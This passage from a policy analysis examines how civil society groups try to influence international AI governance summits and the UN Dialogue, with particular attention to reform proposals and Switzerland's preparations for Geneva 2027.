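Amnesty International's *AI Impact Summit failed to rein in destructive practices* gives the harshest assessment of the Indian summit. Erika Guevara Rosas, a senior director at Amnesty, said that the engagement of civil society and affected communities on rights was "woefully absent from the start". She also accused the participants of covering up the harm AI was doing in India, and called the summits largely irrelevant to binding protection of rights.

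Amnesty had evidence of that harm. In 2024 it documented an automated system in the state of Telangana that excluded thousands of people from social protection, including support for food, income and housing. It had also investigated facial recognition in Hyderabad, the state's capital, in 2021. A host government has little interest in discussing cases like these in front of foreign leaders.

The organisers' main defence came before the summit, when one of them, Singh, called its agenda wide and comprehensive. They could also point to open admission and the many sessions that outside groups ran. This defence is stronger against a complaint about numbers than against Amnesty's, which was about whether people harmed by AI systems could raise those harms with the governments using them.

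Amnesty's standard is also stricter than the test of influence. Amnesty wants binding rules with clear prohibitions, which no summit in the series has had the power to make, so every summit fails the standard however much civil society shaped its declaration. A more useful test would be whether the summit made the Indian government more likely to meet a request it could have met voluntarily, such as publishing an independent review of the Telangana system.

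In New Delhi, companies pledged to improve testing across languages and cultures. Of all the results, this is the closest to a request from the Global Majority, where researchers and campaigners had long complained about systems that work badly in their languages. But companies also had a commercial reason to make the pledge, because India is a large market and a chatbot that fails in Hindi or Tamil will not sell well there. Campaigners may still have made the problem harder to ignore.

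### Slower effects

Looking only at final texts could miss influence that takes years to appear. A group that gets nothing into a declaration may still raise a subject, meet an official who later asks for its advice, or supply a phrase that governments use at the next meeting.

Aneja and Gupta think the UN Dialogue brought into a high-level forum conversations that had mostly taken place among grassroots coalitions and critical academics. Civil society had long warned about the concentration of power in a few technology companies, the lack of capacity in poorer countries, and AI's effects on human rights and the environment. These subjects recurred in the scientific panel's report and some of the side sessions.

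The Paris summit may have had a similar effect. Its work streams covered public service AI, jobs, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, a much wider range of topics than at Bletchley. A union with nothing to say about extreme risks could therefore take part in discussions about the future of work. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found a consensus that the summit had opened more room for competing visions of AI, though with no guarantee that any of them would win.

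But discussing a new subject can also be a substitute for action. Aneja and Gupta point out that researchers and affected communities had documented most of the harms long before the Dialogue, and that the UN has no authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. Once a harm is well known, another panel about it adds little. The claim that influence comes later is also hard to disprove, because a group can repeat it after every failed summit.

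Researchers could test whether civil society changes what is agreed by tracking vocabulary. They would pick a distinctive phrase, such as "information integrity" or "red lines", and record when it first appeared in civil society submissions, government statements and final texts. Campaigners probably helped to spread the phrase if they used it for two years before any government did, but probably did not if a government used it first. General words like "inclusive" would be useless because everyone uses them.

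To find out whether a summit creates new contacts, researchers could ask officials beforehand which outside groups they consult, and ask again a year later. The useful finding would be that an official had called a new group for advice on a draft. Exchanging business cards or sharing a panel is much weaker evidence, because both are routine at conferences. Officials may exaggerate how widely they consult, so researchers should ask the groups as well.

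Both methods need a comparison. More governments might talk about children's safety because campaigners persuaded them at a summit, or because of a court case and a week of newspaper stories. If governments that skipped the summit took up the subject just as quickly, the summit probably had little effect.

The second UN Dialogue offers a good opportunity to test properly whether civil society changes what is agreed. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must get governments to agree on common understandings, which will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. Civil society's requests and governments' opening positions from Geneva are already public. If the common understandings include something like a call for moratoria, which the co-chairs did not list as an area of convergence in 2026, researchers could trace which governments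 changed their positions and ask who persuaded them.

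## What are the options for groups that want more influence?

A group that gets little out of these forums can press them to change their procedures, hold its own events alongside them, or put its effort elsewhere. Large organisations often do all three, but small ones usually have to choose.

### Changing the rules from inside

The most detailed proposals come from the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (GNI), whose members include technology companies and investors as well as rights groups. Both organisations accept that a different government will run each summit, but want every host to follow a predictable procedure.

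The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva*, written after the New Delhi summit, asks hosts to publish a timetable of open consultations, all written submissions, and an explanation of how the comments affected decisions. It also calls for working groups, steering committees or advisory groups through which outsiders can help set the agenda and draft the final text.

Other proposals concern the time between summits. Governments have never explained how a country becomes the next host, so the two organisations want clear rules for choosing hosts, coordinating agendas and arranging participation. They also want each summit to review what governments and companies promised at earlier ones. At a workshop in May 2026, more than 65 people in five regional groups discussed how this could work. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026), they wanted a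 public register giving each promise a named owner and a deadline, with a review halfway between summits and some independent monitoring. The North American group hoped a membership body would eventually carry out annual reviews, but thought a simple tracker might be more achievable at first.

A small permanent secretariat could keep the register and pass documents and contacts from one host to the next, so that campaigners would not have to introduce themselves again every year.

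Participants also preferred working groups and hands-on workshops to conventional panels. Sessions that mix governments with other groups would address the complaint that ministers read out statements and leave. Campaigners learn much more about a government's position by asking follow-up questions than by listening to a prepared speech. But the host can't make ministers attend these sessions.

The easiest reforms to get tend to transfer the least power. A host could adopt many of these ideas on its own, such as publishing submissions, paying for travel and announcing its timetable. Rules for choosing hosts would need the agreement of governments that want to host later, and a secretariat would also need funding. A role in drafting is the hardest change to win, because governments would have to show outsiders a text they were still negotiating, and one large country could refuse.

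The five coalitions that reviewed the first UN Dialogue made similar requests for the second, in New York in May 2027. They asked for help with visas and earlier notice of changes. They also asked the new co-chairs to attend the Internet Governance Forum, about halfway between the two sessions, and use it to develop the agenda. The Global Network Initiative read-out also calls for more regional and online consultations, a clearer account of what the co-chairs do, and stronger links with the AI summit series. The co-chairs and the UN secretariat could do most of this themselves. The coalitions also want more money for the UN human rights office to document harms from AI and advise governments, but that depends on member states and donors.

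The first co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, accepted some of the criticism. On 8 July 2026, the day after the Dialogue, López told a side meeting that Indigenous peoples, women's groups and environmental groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. López urged participants to organise so that these groups could take part next time. Tammsaar wanted the second session to be more substantial and aim for practical results. However, the Global Network Initiative's *Report on Designing AI Governance* records that several civil society organisations at the same meeting said they had had no chance to engage, and that some consultations had been "more monologue than dialogue". López's advice also leaves much of the work to groups with very little money.

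The main objection to this strategy is that a better procedure may not change the result. The Paris consultation, for example, did little to change the closing statement. A host could satisfy all the rules and still reject every proposal, as long as it published its reasons. Aneja and Gupta argue similarly that putting officials, executives and campaigners in one room at the UN Dialogue does not remove the hierarchy between them. They want the UN to stop reopening discussion of harms that researchers have already documented, and instead work on mandatory disclosures and enforceable red lines for those harms. They also propose permanent regional processes with the money and mandate to shape the Dialogue's priorities.

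Supporters of procedural reform can reply that these stronger measures need the consent of governments that have so far refused it, whereas a host can open up its procedure now. Campaigners can also use written reasons later to show a parliamentary committee what its minister rejected and why. This reply is fair as long as the host gives real reasons and a reporter or opposition politician is interested enough to read them.

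### Organising alongside the summits

The organisers of a side event choose its subject, speakers and guests, which no civil society group can do at the summit itself. They can also bring people who would not otherwise come. For example, GNI and the Delhi centre brought nearly 50 academics and civil society leaders from the Global Majority to New Delhi and held two full days of events.

Specialist meetings can discuss technical questions in more depth than a leaders' session can. AI Safety Connect, which also met around the New Delhi summit, brings together officials, company staff and researchers who work on severe risks from AI. They can spend an hour on how to test a model for deception. The disadvantage is that most attendees already take the subject seriously.

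The Participatory AI Research and Practice Symposium (PAIRS) collects ways of involving the public in decisions about AI, from national consultations to discussions in villages and neighbourhoods. It met alongside the New Delhi summit, and the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, lists a third edition alongside the Geneva summit. Davies reports in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that researchers at PAIRS showed that online consultations miss many of the people AI affects, and that organisers need community groups to reach them. This is a useful warning for the UN, which collected much of its input online and in writing.

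The best example of influence in that submission comes from British schools. In 2025 the UK Department for Education commissioned a discussion of generative AI among students. Teachers ran it in their classrooms using a toolkit, and more than 1,000 students gave their views in six weeks, stressing the importance of their relationships with teachers. Davies reports that the government changed its standards for AI in schools as a result, but this is not an independent assessment, because Davies's organisation, Connected by Data, worked on the project. Still, the department that commissioned the discussion also controlled the standards, and few side events have such a direct connection to decision-makers.

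Critics say side events keep campaigners busy in another building while the host counts the events as evidence of participation. Organisers reply that officials do come, and that a private conversation with one official may be more useful than three minutes of speaking time in a plenary. They could support this by publishing how many officials attended and whether any asked for further advice.

### Citizens' assemblies as a source of authority

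Officials often ask campaigners whom they represent. A citizens' assembly can answer this unusually well because its organisers select members by lottery, usually adjusting the result so that the group resembles the population in age, gender and education. Members hear from experts, discuss the subject and vote on recommendations. They have no organisation to defend and did not have to win an election or raise money to take part.

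The People's Panel at the 2023 AI Fringe showed that a public panel can work alongside a summit. Its members, who had no particular experience of AI governance, spent four days following webcasts from Bletchley and questioning experts who had attended the summit. A global assembly linked to the 2025 UN climate conference in Brazil brought together 100 people, chosen by lottery, for more than 40 hours of learning.

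Supporters want to do this for AI on a much larger scale. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens' perspectives* describes a coalition formed in Paris in February 2025 to involve 10,000 people from over 100 countries during 2025 and 2026. France, Switzerland and the UK joined it. It began with a student assembly of nearly 70 people in Paris. However, Davies, writing before the UN Dialogue in July 2026, still described the global exercise as a plan.

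A proposed Citizens' Track would connect such discussions to the UN. Connected by Data's *How can the voices of affected communities be placed more central* (2026) describes it as a link between the Dialogue and public deliberation already under way in many countries, with a casebook of examples. Davies wants assemblies around the world to discuss questions from the first Dialogue and report back to the New York session in 2027. In the longer term, a permanent assembly would contribute to the agenda, and the track would follow what happened to its recommendations.

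Assemblies also have weaknesses. Whoever chooses the question and the experts can steer the result, and 100 people cannot represent every country's experience of AI. Above all, governments can ignore them. The Irish parliament, by contrast, set up a citizens' assembly and arranged in advance for a committee to consider its report. The assembly recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and voters approved the change in a referendum the next year. Nobody at an AI summit has made a comparable promise to consider an assembly's recommendations.

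Supporters of an assembly can point to a 2025 KPMG survey, cited by Davies, in which 70 per cent of people across 42 countries considered AI regulation necessary. Such a survey is very weak evidence of which rules people would accept once they knew the drawbacks, and an assembly is a good way to find out. Before raising money for thousands of participants, however, the organisers should persuade at least one government to respond publicly to each recommendation.

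### Staying away or going elsewhere

A month before the New Delhi summit, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, asked other campaigners, "Should we even engage?" The institute had been on the guest list for the Bletchley summit.

AI Now argues for staying away because summits help to legitimise voluntary promises. Governments get a declaration and companies get credit for a pledge, which can create "the illusion of progress" while business continues as usual. Campaigners who attend may add to that impression, because a host can cite their presence as evidence that the process was inclusive. AI Now also argues that the fights most likely to succeed are national or very local, such as those over data centres, and preparing for a summit takes time away from them.

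The institute nevertheless found reasons to join the argument around the summit. Bletchley's emphasis on existential risk had provoked a debate about harms already happening. The Paris summit's theme of AI in the public interest had given campaigners an opening to talk about competition, although news coverage mostly focused on President Macron promoting French companies. For New Delhi, AI Now and two partner organisations planned a series of conversations with critics such as Timnit Gebru, Karen Hao and Naomi Klein. The series would let them use the summit's publicity without depending on the organisers for a place on stage.

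Groups can also hold a counter-summit, a rival to the official meeting. Critics of the G7 held one in Geneva in June 2026 to discuss AI and inequality, while the G7 met at Évian, farther along Lake Geneva (Swissinfo, *Geneva G7 counter-summit debates perils of AI*, 2026). The organisers do not need accreditation from the official summit's host and can give the best speaking slots to people harmed by AI. But ministers rarely come, so organisers usually have to influence them through the press or the public.

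The World Social Forum shows how large a counter-summit can become. It first met in Brazil in 2001, at the same time as the World Economic Forum in Davos, and later drew tens of thousands of people. Its charter prevents anyone from taking positions in the forum's name, which helped very different movements stay together but meant that governments never received a common list of demands. A counter-summit on AI would also have to choose between keeping a broad coalition together and making common demands.

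Courts and legislatures can compel a government or company to act, which summits cannot. In 2020, privacy groups and a union federation won a case in a Dutch court, which ruled that a government system for predicting welfare fraud violated the right to private life. The government stopped using the system. In California, advocacy groups sponsored the law that requires large AI developers to have safety frameworks.

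The strongest objection is that some groups have no such alternative. A digital rights organisation in a small country may have weak courts at home and no way to sue a developer in California. An international meeting may be its only chance to question the company or government whose decisions matter. If the best-known critics stay away, the organisation also loses allies, and executives face fewer difficult questions.

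People who favour leaving can answer that much useful scrutiny, such as tracking the Seoul commitments, can be done without attending. This is less convincing for groups that rely on personal contact. A boycott also works only if the host would miss the people who stay away, and a host with hundreds of applications can easily replace a harsh critic with a milder one. If its members could first agree on what they wanted, a large coalition could do better by publishing conditions for attending, such as an early look at the draft and a written reply to its comments.

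### Disagreements within civil society

That agreement is hard to reach because some groups prioritize catastrophic risk and others prioritize harms to rights and work. ICT4Peace, a Swiss foundation that works on technology and security, prioritizes catastrophic risk. Its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit* page lists newspaper articles and a November 2026 speech in China in which its founder, Daniel Stauffacher, links the Geneva summit to extreme AI risks. Groups like this argue that a catastrophe may be irreversible and that governments have little time to prepare.

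Participants in the May 2026 workshop repeatedly named human rights as their first priority. They wanted the summit to address biometric surveillance, the taking of communities' data without consent, and data centres' use of energy and water, as well as longer-term frontier risks. AI Now is more critical of the attention given to the most advanced systems, and thinks summit commitments have neglected labour, competition and children's safety. People who share these concerns point out that the harms they describe are already hurting people.

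Hosts can exploit disagreement among civil society groups. Agendas are short, and a government can invite the groups that share its priorities and still say that it has included civil society. In 2023, the British government largely invited frontier AI specialists who shared its priorities.

The two camps have more in common than their public arguments suggest. In their read-out on the UN Dialogue, the coalitions ask governments to ban or suspend AI systems that meaningfully increase chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and they list these systems alongside mass surveillance. At the side meeting on 8 July, a group discussing safety proposed a duty for developers to keep increasingly autonomous systems controllable. Both camps could also ask for independent testing and public reports of serious incidents without agreeing on which incidents matter most, though they would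 disagree again over what to test for first.

### Two bodies that give outsiders formal rights

Employers and workers have votes at the International Labour Organization (ILO). Each member country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate to the annual conference. They vote individually, so a worker delegate can oppose their own government. A new labour convention needs two thirds of the votes cast. If everyone votes, governments have only half, so they cannot adopt a convention alone. If all the employer delegates or all the worker delegates join them, they have three quarters and can outvote the remaining group.

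A convention binds only the countries that ratify it, but every member must submit each new convention to its parliament or other competent authority, normally within a year. A union can file a complaint if a country breaks a convention it has ratified.

An AI forum that copied this system would give companies and civil society one delegate each per country. The civil society delegate would be harder to choose. Governments at the ILO must select worker delegates in agreement with the most representative unions, and union members can be counted. Most groups that work on AI have few or no members. A country's single civil society seat could go to a children's charity, a digital rights group or an institute worried about loss of control, and the government would be tempted to pick the group friendliest to it. Unions could fill the seat more easily, but they do not represent patients or schoolchildren.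 The ILO's system is also based on a treaty, and the summit series has none.

The right to complain would transfer to AI summits much more easily than the right to vote. A consumer group could report that a company had broken its published safety framework, and the summit host would publish the complaint and ask the company for a written reply. This would require only a host willing to run the procedure and companies willing to answer.

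The Open Government Partnership, which eight governments founded in 2011, uses action plans instead of votes. Each member government writes its plan with civil society groups at home and must explain how it used their suggestions. Independent reviewers then report on what the government did. Governments and civil society have equal numbers of seats on the international steering committee. In 2016 the committee made Azerbaijan an inactive member for restricting civil society groups.

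The partnership's commitments are voluntary, and a government can fill its plan with things it already intended to do. A government that loses good standing suffers some damage to its reputation and very little else. Companies also don't have an equal role, so this model would need to be extended to cover developers' promises.

It is still the easier of the two to adapt, because a few willing governments could start without a treaty. Davies recommends that the UN Dialogue work with the partnership. After the Geneva summit, for example, Kenya could work with groups in Nairobi to write a plan for carrying out the declaration, and a reviewer could report before the next summit. Kenya's government would have to answer for the plan, and the groups could help write it without needing visas.

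### How Switzerland is preparing Geneva 2027

Switzerland began consulting more than a year before its AI summit. ICT4Peace's *Shaping Switzerland's AI Summit Strategy* (2026) combines written comments from an open call with the results of an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026, which two Swiss ambassadors helped to moderate. About 40 people attended the roundtable, and 52 of the 55 submissions had substantive answers, according to ICT4Peace's *Publication of the Report on the first Pre-event*. The results reached a government discussion platform on 13 April, early enough to influence the plans. But the results do not name contributors, so outsiders cannot tell whether a proposal came from a company or a charity.

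The Swiss communications office also co-hosted the workshop in May. Its officials said that they wanted continuity between summits and more involvement from the Global South, and that they were considering how to make the series more stable without duplicating the UN Dialogue.

On 12 August the Swiss government, known as the Federal Council, set prosperity for all and the safe, responsible use of AI as its two priorities under the theme of innovation and trust. It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a physicist who ran the CERN laboratory near Geneva from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate to coordinate preparations. She has long experience of getting governments to work together on science. The Federal Council (2026) put the cost of the main event at about CHF 6 million and said that sponsors would not influence the agenda or political outcomes.

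The Road to Geneva series of preparatory events is open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. C4DT, a digital trust centre at the Swiss university EPFL, held one of the approved events, the *AI Sovereignty* (2026) conference, near Lausanne on 10 November. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications describes the series as a way to start discussions before the summit. That role does not oblige anyone to respond to participants' proposals.

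| Proposal from civil society | Swiss preparations so far |
|---|---|
| Consult early and openly | Mostly met: a written call in April, a workshop in May and open events since |
| Explain how comments affected decisions | Not in the plans announced in August |
| Let outsiders help to draft the outcome | Not in the August plans, which put ministries and the delegate in charge |
| Keep a register of earlier promises | Officials support continuity but have announced no register |
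| Pay for travel from the Global Majority | Involvement is a stated priority, with no dedicated fund in the August plans |
| Explain how countries become hosts | Still unclear for 2028 |

The Swiss have done best on timing but have been much less specific about money. One travel subsidy linked to the summit, from Swissnex, a Swiss network that promotes science and innovation abroad, offers most participants CHF 2,000 and extra help to people from non-profits. But it pays for a week in San Francisco, and the selectors look for influence in Switzerland, so it will not help a group from Dhaka get to Geneva. If a trip to the summit cost CHF 3,000, the organisers could cover 200 people for CHF 600,000, a tenth of the estimated cost of the main event.

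The choice of the next host shows how little has changed between summits. The United Arab Emirates has announced that it will host the 2028 summit, but in May Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan had both expressed interest in hosting future summits.

Campaigners can reasonably ask Switzerland to hold the Geneva summit to the standard it has publicly set for the UN. At the UN Dialogue in July, Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the summit, spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition. He called for truly multistakeholder processes and said the UN should set an example in its own practices, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). At a Road to Geneva event in September, however, Rösti said the summit's most important aim was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects, according to Netzwoche's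 *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026).

Members of the Swiss parliament have since pushed for more. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) reported in October that thirty of them had formed a group on AI before the summit and a planned consultation on Swiss AI rules. Schurter's *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (2026) reports that members from every parliamentary group called for the summit to centre on global AI risks. Linda de Ventura, a Social Democrat, and 14 colleagues went further with a motion asking the government to use the Geneva summit to begin work on a legally binding agreement on severe risks. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported on 13 November that the government opposed the motion, although it shared some of the concern.

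The government is more open to a separate cross-party motion that asks for greater ambition and the money to support it. After initial hesitation, it now recommends that parliament accept the motion, according to Andrey (2026), in *Parldigi direkt*, a column of 25 November. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of parliament who supports the motion, wants an independent Swiss institute to test AI models. He also wants Geneva to become the place where countries negotiate rules for the most dangerous systems, as Basel is for banking rules.

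Groups worried about extreme risks have got much of what they wanted from this debate. Stauffacher had made a similar case in a leading Swiss newspaper in mid-September, though the article may not have persuaded anyone in parliament. Groups that care most about surveillance or work could also make their case in the press. A motion binds the government only if both chambers pass it, so these groups still have time to ask members of parliament how much of any new money would pay for travel.
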